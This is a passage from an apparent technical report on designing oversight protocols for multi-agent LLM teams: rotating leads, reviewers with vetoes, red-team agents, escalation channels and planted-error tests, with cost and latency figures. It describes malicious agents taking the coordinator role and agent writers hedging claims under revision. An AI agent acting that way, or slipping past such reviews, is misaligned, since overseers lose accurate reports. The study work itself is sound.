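A final check by another agent closes that gap. If the extra agent also misses half of the errors, the failure rate under rotation falls to

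$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5}{5} = 19.4\%.$$

But a fixed lead can also have a final check. If all five of its bad rounds rest on one premise, and the checker finds that premise half the time, the failure rate falls to 10%. Most of the benefit in this example comes from having a second agent examine the work, which a reviewer can do without taking over the lead.

The calculation also assumes that one particular agent is faulty. If every agent instead randomly spoils 20% of the rounds it leads, rotation doesn't change the expected number of bad rounds. If all five agents treat customer IDs as unique when they aren't, every round is bad regardless of which agent leads.

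### Evidence from related systems

A direct test would put a false premise into the first lead's plan and compare teams that keep that lead with teams that replace it. None of the studies discussed here does this with a language-model team, and such a test may not exist yet.

The closest comparison of fixed and rotating leaders measures delay. Jo simulated the worst case for both, in which malicious agents lead one after another. Each additional malicious agent made both designs slower. The fixed leader could retry for up to three rounds before losing the role, while the rotating design replaced its leader after one. Jo's own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Workers answer in parallel, evaluators score every answer, and the system combines the scores in a way that a dishonest minority of evaluators can't easily distort. It took about 221 seconds however many agents were malicious.

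On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo estimates 64 for a leader whose answer needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose answer needs a simple majority. Jo assumed, rather than observed, that the leader would propose roughly the worst answer that could still win, which with nine workers would be the fourth-best and the fifth-best respectively. The comparison therefore shows how many correct answers a system could lose to a poor leader, not how many it would usually lose. DecentLLMs' evaluators also included much stronger models than its workers. Still, the comparison illustrates the risk that voters will accept a mediocre proposal when they see only one at a time.

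*Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun et al., 2026) compared fixed and rotating coordinators in a system without language models. Five clients trained a shared fire detector without pooling their images, and in each round a coordinator combined their updates. With no attacker, balanced accuracy was 0.9575 with a fixed coordinator and 0.9565 with a rotating one. Both designs took about the same time to expel an attacker that made subtle changes, 16.7 rounds with a fixed coordinator and 16.0 with a rotating one.

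Rotation created one new risk, that a malicious client could become the coordinator. This happened once before the system expelled the client. Accuracy did not suffer, but the attacker could not have taken that role if a trusted fixed server had been coordinating. The incident is a real example of the bad round that the calculation showed to be guaranteed. The handover was also unusually easy, because the outgoing coordinator passed on numerical records of each client's behaviour that its successor could use exactly. A lead agent would pass on written notes, which can contain the false premise.

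Elections can also split agents into factions. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. The agents ran on models from three to five families, and nothing in the task made one candidate better than another. When agents could see each other's model family, they formed factions along those lines. They needed about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens, and groups of 12 succeeded 14% less often. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them or replaced them with colours.

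The labels also led to worse answers. When groups answered GPQA-Diamond questions by submitting their elected leader's answer, those with visible labels were right 9% to 11% less often. In another game, where agents had to agree on which peers to remove, labels reduced the success rate by 11% in groups of nine and by 39% in groups of 12. A team of mixed models voting on whether to remove its lead could likewise split by model family rather than by the evidence about customer IDs. Hiding the names should help, and a failed test is a safer trigger for removing the lead than a vote.

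To test rotation on the migration, researchers could plant errors in some plans, leave others sound, and compare four arrangements: the first lead continues, the first lead continues under a reviewer with a veto, a new lead inherits the first lead's notes, or a new lead starts from the user's request and the workers' reports.

### The lead's authority

Rotation changes which agent leads but not the powers of the role. Some evidence suggests that those powers can do harm regardless of who holds them. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested one of these powers, the power to reject a worker's output and make the worker revise it.

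Five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about gaming laptops from product listings and customer reviews. The manager could send work back at most twice per run in the hierarchical version of the team, but could only comment in the flat version. Both versions used the same models in the same roles, and each produced one report on each of 43 laptops. A panel of five models scored the reports from 1 to 5.

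The flat teams averaged 4.72 for usefulness, against 4.62 for the hierarchical teams, and their lead in clarity was about as small. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

The gap between the hierarchical and flat reports arose during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and hedging. When told to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added qualifications. The second draft had about two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words than the first. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent work back, the hierarchical reports scored no worse than the flat ones. Each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but weak drafts may have attracted more revisions, and the drop is half as large if three runs in which the manager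 asked for a third revision are excluded.

This matters for dissent because the writers seem to have softened their claims instead of reconsidering them. A copying worker that reports "the ID does not identify a customer" might, given the same kind of order, revise this to "some IDs may not be unique". A new lead that read only the revised report would see only the weaker objection, so the program should also give it the worker's original wording.

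The result has several weaknesses. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat version in 21 of 39 non-tied judgments, but they often disagreed with each other. The extra hedging may sometimes have been justified. The versions also differed in what the manager read, not just in authority. The hierarchical manager read the team's whole shared record, while the flat one read only the latest output.

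Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and reduces it when the manager can only give an opinion. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. In 85 of the 86 reports, every product specification was already correct, so the manager had almost no factual errors to fix. The researchers also did not plant a mistake in the manager's instructions. A reasonable precaution is to let a lead order a revision only after a failed check, whether or not the role rotates.

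Anthropic also varied the hierarchy in swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt named an agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. Another set out which teams to form, and a third only told the agents to form teams and work together. The prompts made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal the benefit of a good lead. The choice of model had a much clearer effect, at least on how much of their code the agents merged.

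Whether a lead matters probably depends on the team. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) distinguishes teams that reach the answer without direction, where a leader has nothing to add, from teams that need direction to improve. A designer can test this by running the task once without a lead's instructions. If the results are as good as they are with a lead, rotating the role is unlikely to help.

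### What a handover costs

A new lead has to learn what has happened so far. If the record of the run is 30,000 tokens long, four handovers add 120,000 tokens of reading, a 30% increase for a run that would otherwise use 400,000. A 2,000-token summary would cut the added reading to 8,000 tokens, but if the old lead writes it, the summary may present an assumption such as "customer IDs are unique" as a fact. Starting without any notes avoids that problem but discards sound work.

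A better handover record separates what the old lead assumed from what somebody checked. For the migration, one line might read: "Customer IDs are unique. Source: documentation. Not checked against the table." The record should also list irreversible steps. The program, not the old lead, should attach the workers' first answers and any open objections. The new lead can then read the user's request and the workers' evidence and sketch its own plan before opening the old one. The same order protects the independence of workers' first answers, and a sketch takes far less work than a complete new plan.

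Changing leads mid-step can introduce new errors. If the new lead tells the copying worker to identify customers by both company and ID while the worker moving the orders still has the old brief, the orders get mixed up just as they would after the old lead's bad repair. The program should change leads only between steps and withdraw every brief that depends on a revised premise. In the migration, the best time to change leads is after planning and before the first overwrite.

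Fixed turns also put weaker agents in charge. If the best of five agents produces a good plan 90% of the time and the other four do so 70% of the time, having them plan equally often lowers the rate of good plans from 90% to 74%. Leading may be a separate skill from answering questions. In *How to Train a Leader* (2025), teams with an untrained leader struggled to beat their individual members, while teams with a trained leader did better than every member in nearly all categories.

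The designer can limit these losses by rotating the lead role among two or three capable models from different families instead of the whole team. Eligibility rules also help. In the fire-detection system, a client could become coordinator only if the system had never flagged it as malicious and it had responded reliably in recent rounds. A similar rule for agents could exclude any lead whose plan failed a reproducible test. The rule should not count an agent's objections against it, since that would penalize the copying worker for reporting the duplicate IDs.

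## Choosing, combining and paying for the protocols

A system that applied all five techniques to every task would put a lot of effort into checking sound plans, and it might still lose objections at the one stage that needed attention. A designer can narrow the choice with a planted-error test, then adjust it for how serious a mistake would be and whether any test can settle a dispute.

### Where to start

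In the hypothetical test of 200 planted errors, improving voicing or uptake could stop more errors than improving noticing, even though the most errors were lost at noticing. Because the four rates multiply, perfect voicing or perfect uptake would raise the share of errors stopped from 9% to 18%, while perfect noticing would raise it to 15%. The designer should start with the stage that has the lowest rate, unless no available technique can raise it much.

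| Stage with the lowest rate | Try first | Add if the rate stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Independent first answers to fixed questions | A red-team agent with access to all the data |
| Voicing | An escalation channel, with encouragement to use it | First answers that the program stores and passes on |
| Uptake | A veto for objections with reproducible evidence | A new lead after two failed revisions |
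| Repair | Rerunning the failed test on every revision | A person who decides when revisions keep failing |

The choice also depends on the type of error. First answers help when the evidence is in one worker's data. If an error can be found only by comparing two workers' findings, no first answer will reveal it, and a red-team agent is the better first choice.

Suppose the logs from the migration show that the copying worker usually mentions repeated IDs in its reasoning but rarely in its report. A red-team agent would then mostly rediscover a fact the system already had, whereas an escalation channel would pass it to someone who could act on it. The designer should repeat the test after each change, because the lead may dismiss the extra reports.

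### Stakes, reversibility and objective checks

The more harm a mistake could do, the more checking is worthwhile, and when to check depends on whether the step can be undone. If a person can restore the old result in a few minutes, the system can proceed and record objections for later, but the program should hold a step that destroys data until somebody has answered the objections. Sometimes the easiest safeguard is to make the step reversible. For example, keeping the old database for a month protects the migration against errors that none of the agents noticed.

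The choice of technique depends on whether an objective check can settle the question. A query can show whether two customers share an ID, so a red-team agent and an evidence-based veto suit that question well. Whether to merge the two companies' loyalty schemes is a matter of judgment. A devil's advocate can argue against the plan, but a person should decide, because a reviewer with a veto would only replace the lead's opinion with its own.

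For the migration, these considerations favour first answers, a red-team pass and a reviewer who can block the overwrite step. An escalation channel is also worth having, since it adds almost no overhead when unused. Rotation adds little, because a reviewer already gives the plan a second reader.

### Tokens and expected losses

The figures in this example are illustrative. The lead uses 20,000 tokens and each of the five workers uses 30,000, so the run takes 170,000 tokens without any protocol.

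| Addition | Tokens | Share of the original run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent first answers | 15,000 | 8.8% |
| Red-team pass | 10,000 | 5.9% |
| Review with one revision | 55,000 | 32.4% |
| All three | 80,000 | 47.1% |

Each worker gets 3,000 tokens for its first answer, enough for a few queries and a short record. The fuller version described earlier would give each worker 8,000 tokens and add 24% instead of 9%.

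At a hypothetical price of \$5 per million tokens, all three additions cost \$0.40. Suppose that 5% of plans are wrong, that an error costs \$20,000, and that the additions raise the share of errors stopped from 9% to 30%. The expected loss avoided is

$$0.05 \times (0.30 - 0.09) \times 20{,}000 = \$210.$$

False rejections cost far more than the tokens, at about \$32 per migration given the earlier rate of 17% and \$200 of an engineer's time for each. The additions would still break even if they raised the share of errors stopped by only 3.3 percentage points. This assumes that false rejections waste time but don't spoil sound plans. If one in six caused a \$20,000 failure, as in the earlier break-even example, the protocols would do more harm than good.

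For the weekly sales summary, where an error costs \$50, the same improvement would avoid only 53 cents in losses. False rejections at \$10 each would cost \$1.62, so the review should be dropped. First answers and a red-team pass would cost at most 12.5 cents, because the summary is a smaller job than the migration. They would pay for themselves if they stopped five percentage points more of the errors and rarely interrupted sound work.

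### How published token costs compare

Published measurements suggest that the review is the item most likely to exceed its budget. In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev, a simulated software company, on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the first version of the code used 8.6%. They studied only one system, whose programmer and reviewer pass the code back and forth in conversation.

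Much of that token use comes from reading. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code changes written by agents, reviewing took about 85% of the tokens and fixing what the reviewers found took about one in seven. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent code-review pipelines use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of those tokens are context that agents read but do not act on. The migration budget of 55,000 tokens is therefore plausible, and the easiest way to reduce it is to give the reviewer the plan, the first answers and the red-team finding instead of the whole record.

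A review can also use more tokens than the work it checks when the task is small. In Tanveer's experiment, having a model review and revise its own mathematics solutions raised token use from 668 to 2,207 per problem. Each additional correct answer took about 26,000 tokens when the model reviewed itself and 24,000 with the better reviewer from another model family.

Designers may also underestimate the total. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes DCI, a system in which four agents make private proposals, challenge each other's and then choose one. Based on the number of agents and rounds, the paper estimates about 80,000 tokens per session, but the measured average was 238,000 because the agents kept rereading the growing record. If the migration's protocols overran by the same factor, they would add 140% to the run instead of 47%. The tokens would still cost only about \$1.20.

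### Waiting time

Time and tokens add up differently, because agents can work at the same time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expresses the difference with two formulas. If step $o$ takes time $t(o)$ and costs $c(o)$, then

$$T = \max_{p}\sum_{o\in p} t(o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = \sum_{o} c(o),$$

where $p$ ranges over the chains of steps that have to wait for one another. The longest chain, called the critical path, sets the waiting time $T$, while every step adds to the cost $C$.

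Suppose the migration takes 20 minutes: two for planning, 15 for the workers and three for assembling the result. Collecting first answers overlaps with the lead's planning and adds one minute, as in the earlier example. The red-team pass starts once the plan is finished and adds three minutes. Review adds 11 minutes, with four for the first review, three for the revision and four for the second review. Together the protocols add 15 minutes, or 75%, mostly for review. If a person has to settle a deadlock, waiting for a reply may take longer than everything else.

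Collecting answers in parallel adds some delay, because the program has to wait for the slowest worker. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) measured a tutoring system in which three agents answer at once and a fourth combines their answers. With ten simultaneous users, the parallel phase took 27% or 37% longer than a typical single agent, depending on the class of service bought from the provider. The effect grows with the number of workers. If five workers' times are independent and follow the same distribution, the median wait for all five equals the 87th percentile for one. A time limit on first answers would stop one slow worker from delaying the rest, but the program needs to record a missing answer as missing, not as agreement.

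Running checks in sequence can add much more time. In *1-2-3 Check* (2025), replacing a single agent with three that worked in sequence to protect private information raised the response time from 3.9 to 38.4 seconds with GPT-4.1, and from 8.0 to 28.9 seconds with o4-mini. In *DynAMO* (2026), the same asset-management workflows took a median of 308.5 seconds in sequence and 190.5 in parallel. Workflows in which each step depended on the previous one gained little from running in parallel, and reviewing a plan and then revising it is one such workflow.

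More steps don't always mean a longer wait. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a team running on a small model answered in 7.9 seconds on average, against 21.8 for a single agent using the same model. The team made more calls, but each call had a short prompt, while the single agent reread its whole history at every turn. Giving the reviewer less to read therefore saves time as well as tokens.

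How much delay matters depends on who is waiting for the result. In the survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 14.8% of respondents with deployed agents called delay a critical obstacle and 59.3% called it a marginal one. A company can run its migration overnight, when 15 more minutes make no difference.

### How the protocols affect one another

A plan built on a false premise can still be consistent, so it helps to give the reviewer the workers' first answers to compare it with. If the copying worker wrote that an ID does not identify a customer, but the plan uses the ID as if it does, the reviewer knows which query to run. The red-team agent may already have run that query, and its reproducible result can justify a veto where a difference of opinion couldn't.

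The reviewer may still approve a faulty plan. An escalation channel covers that case, because the copying worker can report the duplicates when it finds them. The report should go to a person or to an agent that has not yet taken a position. A reviewer who has approved the plan would be judging an objection to its own decision, which the veto was meant to stop the lead from doing.

Adding reviewers that run on the same model helps less than adding independent ones. In the earlier voting example, three reviewers each catch 60% of faulty plans, and together they catch 94% if their verdicts are independent. If one shared draw decides all three verdicts half the time, they catch only 77%, which is less than the 84% caught by two independent reviewers. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues make the same point with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which several imperfect layers stop most errors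 only if their holes are in different places. They therefore recommend mixing models from different providers.

Agreement between protocols can also mislead. The copying worker's first answer, the red-team finding and an escalated report may all rest on the same query. If that query is wrong, all three are wrong, so the program should group objections by their evidence before anyone counts them.

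### What happens when systems combine techniques

Most of the studies discussed so far tested one technique at a time, but Gomez combined an escalation tool with a written policy. In 2024, Huang and colleagues combined permission to challenge with an inspecting agent, and this solved only about one more problem in 164 than the inspector alone. No study has tested rotation with a language-model team, either alone or in combination.

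DCI is the most complete of these protocols. It has private proposals, structured challenges, blocking objections, a minority report that records dissenters' reasons, and a list of conditions for reopening the decision. When a language model scored answers to 45 tasks from 1 to 10, DCI averaged 8.24, compared with 7.75 for an unstructured debate and 8.84 for a single agent. DCI beat the single agent only on the five tasks that depended on combining scattered information, by 9.56 to 9.25, and did much worse on the five routine tasks, scoring 5.39 against 7.88. Five tasks of each kind is a very small sample, but the pattern supports saving elaborate protocols for problems where agents know different things.

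DCI produced a minority report in 98% of sessions, yet its answers raised fewer objections than the single agent's, 3.8 per task compared with 7.3. Requiring a section for dissent evidently doesn't guarantee much dissent. Blocking objections also don't always block a decision, because a session can close with a serious objection remaining if one option leads by a clear margin or has enough support. The copying worker's warning could therefore end up in the minority report while the migration went ahead.

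The order in which a system adds techniques can matter too. *POIROT* (2026) asked agents to work out which of them had caused a team's failure, and added the phases of its protocol one by one. Having each agent assess itself first raised accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points over a direct vote. Sharing those assessments lowered it by 12.9 points, and letting agents question one another raised it by only 0.4. The full protocol never did significantly better than self-assessment alone, and it did significantly worse in four of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Identifying which agent caused a failure is different from objecting to a plan, but the result is a good reason to measure the effect of each addition instead of assuming that more discussion helps.

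### An order for introducing them

It makes sense for the designer to start with techniques that only add information, and to let the reviewer stop work only as the last step, once the designer knows how often the reviewer is wrong.

1. Log every brief, report and tool result, and run the planted-error test on the system as it is.
2. Back up the data and have the program hold destructive steps while an objection is open.
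3. Add first answers, with a short list of questions for each kind of task.
4. Add a red-team pass whose findings go to the lead as advice.
5. Open the escalation channel, with a named recipient and a deadline for replies.
6. Let a reviewer record verdicts that block nothing, then make its evidence-backed rejections binding if it rarely rejects sound plans.
7. Replace the lead only if revisions keep failing the same test.

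The reviewer needs a fairly long trial period. If it rejects none of 60 sound plans, its true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 5%. With only ten sound plans and no rejections, the rate could be as high as about 26%.

### Removing one protocol at a time

Once several protocols are running, the designer can find out which ones matter by removing each in turn. For the three in the migration budget, the test has five conditions: the full system, three versions that each omit one protocol (first answers, the red-team pass or the review), and a version with no protocols. Every condition uses the same 100 plans with planted errors and the same 100 sound plans. The designer compares the share of errors stopped, the share of sound plans spoiled, token use and waiting time. At the budgeted token counts, the five conditions use about 218 million tokens in total, or \$1,090 at the hypothetical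 price.

With 100 planted errors per condition, differences smaller than about 13 percentage points may be due to chance, though using the same plans in every condition makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

Removing one protocol at a time can hide the value of protocols that overlap. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, two agents had the same role, and removing either one changed almost nothing because the other took over. First answers and the red-team pass could overlap in this way if both reveal the duplicate IDs. Each would look useless when removed alone, and a designer who then dropped both would lose the protection entirely. Testing all eight combinations of the three protocols avoids this problem and costs only about 50% more than removing them one at a time. Five protocols have 32 combinations, so it is better to remove them one at a time and then test the pairs that seem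 to overlap.

A model's prediction of the effect can't replace running the test. When Lu and colleagues had a model estimate how a team would do without one or more of its agents, the model was wrong on 30% to 52% of planning tasks, usually because it predicted success where the smaller team failed.

*PublicAgent* (2025) offers a useful method for these comparisons. When an agent was removed, the orchestrator took over its work, and judges compared the reports without knowing which system had written them. In the migration, the lead should likewise be free to check for duplicates itself when the red-team agent is absent.

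The lead should also get the tokens that the removed protocol would have used, because extra computation can help on its own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found 123 published comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them the advantage disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers. The correct number of samples is larger than it looks. For $K$ agents that debate for $T$ rounds and read only the previous round's messages, one run costs as many tokens as

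$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of tokens in a single call that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls, but with $r = 0.5$ they use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

To show that a protocol helps, the designer should compare it with a baseline that uses at least as many tokens, or no more tokens if the aim is to show that it doesn't help. For the migration, one baseline gives the lead all 80,000 extra tokens to recheck its own plan. Another uses a single agent throughout, since Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

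The results may not carry over to other kinds of work. *TeamMedAgents* (2025) tested teamwork mechanisms separately on medical questions and found that leadership helped most on one set of image questions, while having agents monitor each other helped most on another.

### When a protocol has become empty

A protocol can keep producing records after it has stopped affecting decisions. The clearest sign is a long series of objections that change nothing. Either the objections are poor or the lead ignores good ones, and the designer can find out which by planting an error. If the lead dismisses a correct objection to the planted error, the designer should give objections more force. If the lead accepts it, the agents that raised the earlier objections need better evidence or narrower instructions.

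If a person always overrules a reviewer's vetoes, the reviewer may be rejecting sound plans, or the person may be approving everything to keep work moving. Auditing a sample of the overruled vetoes will show which. Unanswered reports are simpler to deal with, because the recipient is missing, overloaded or unsure what to do. The program should count them and send them to somebody else after the deadline.

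A reviewer that never objects is harder to assess. If 5% of plans are faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of those, it has a 16% chance of finding nothing wrong in 60 plans, even if it works as intended. The designer can test it sooner by planting an error every month or so, in a trial run that can't touch real data, than by waiting for a real error. If the reviewer keeps missing the planted errors, the designer should replace it or stop paying for it.
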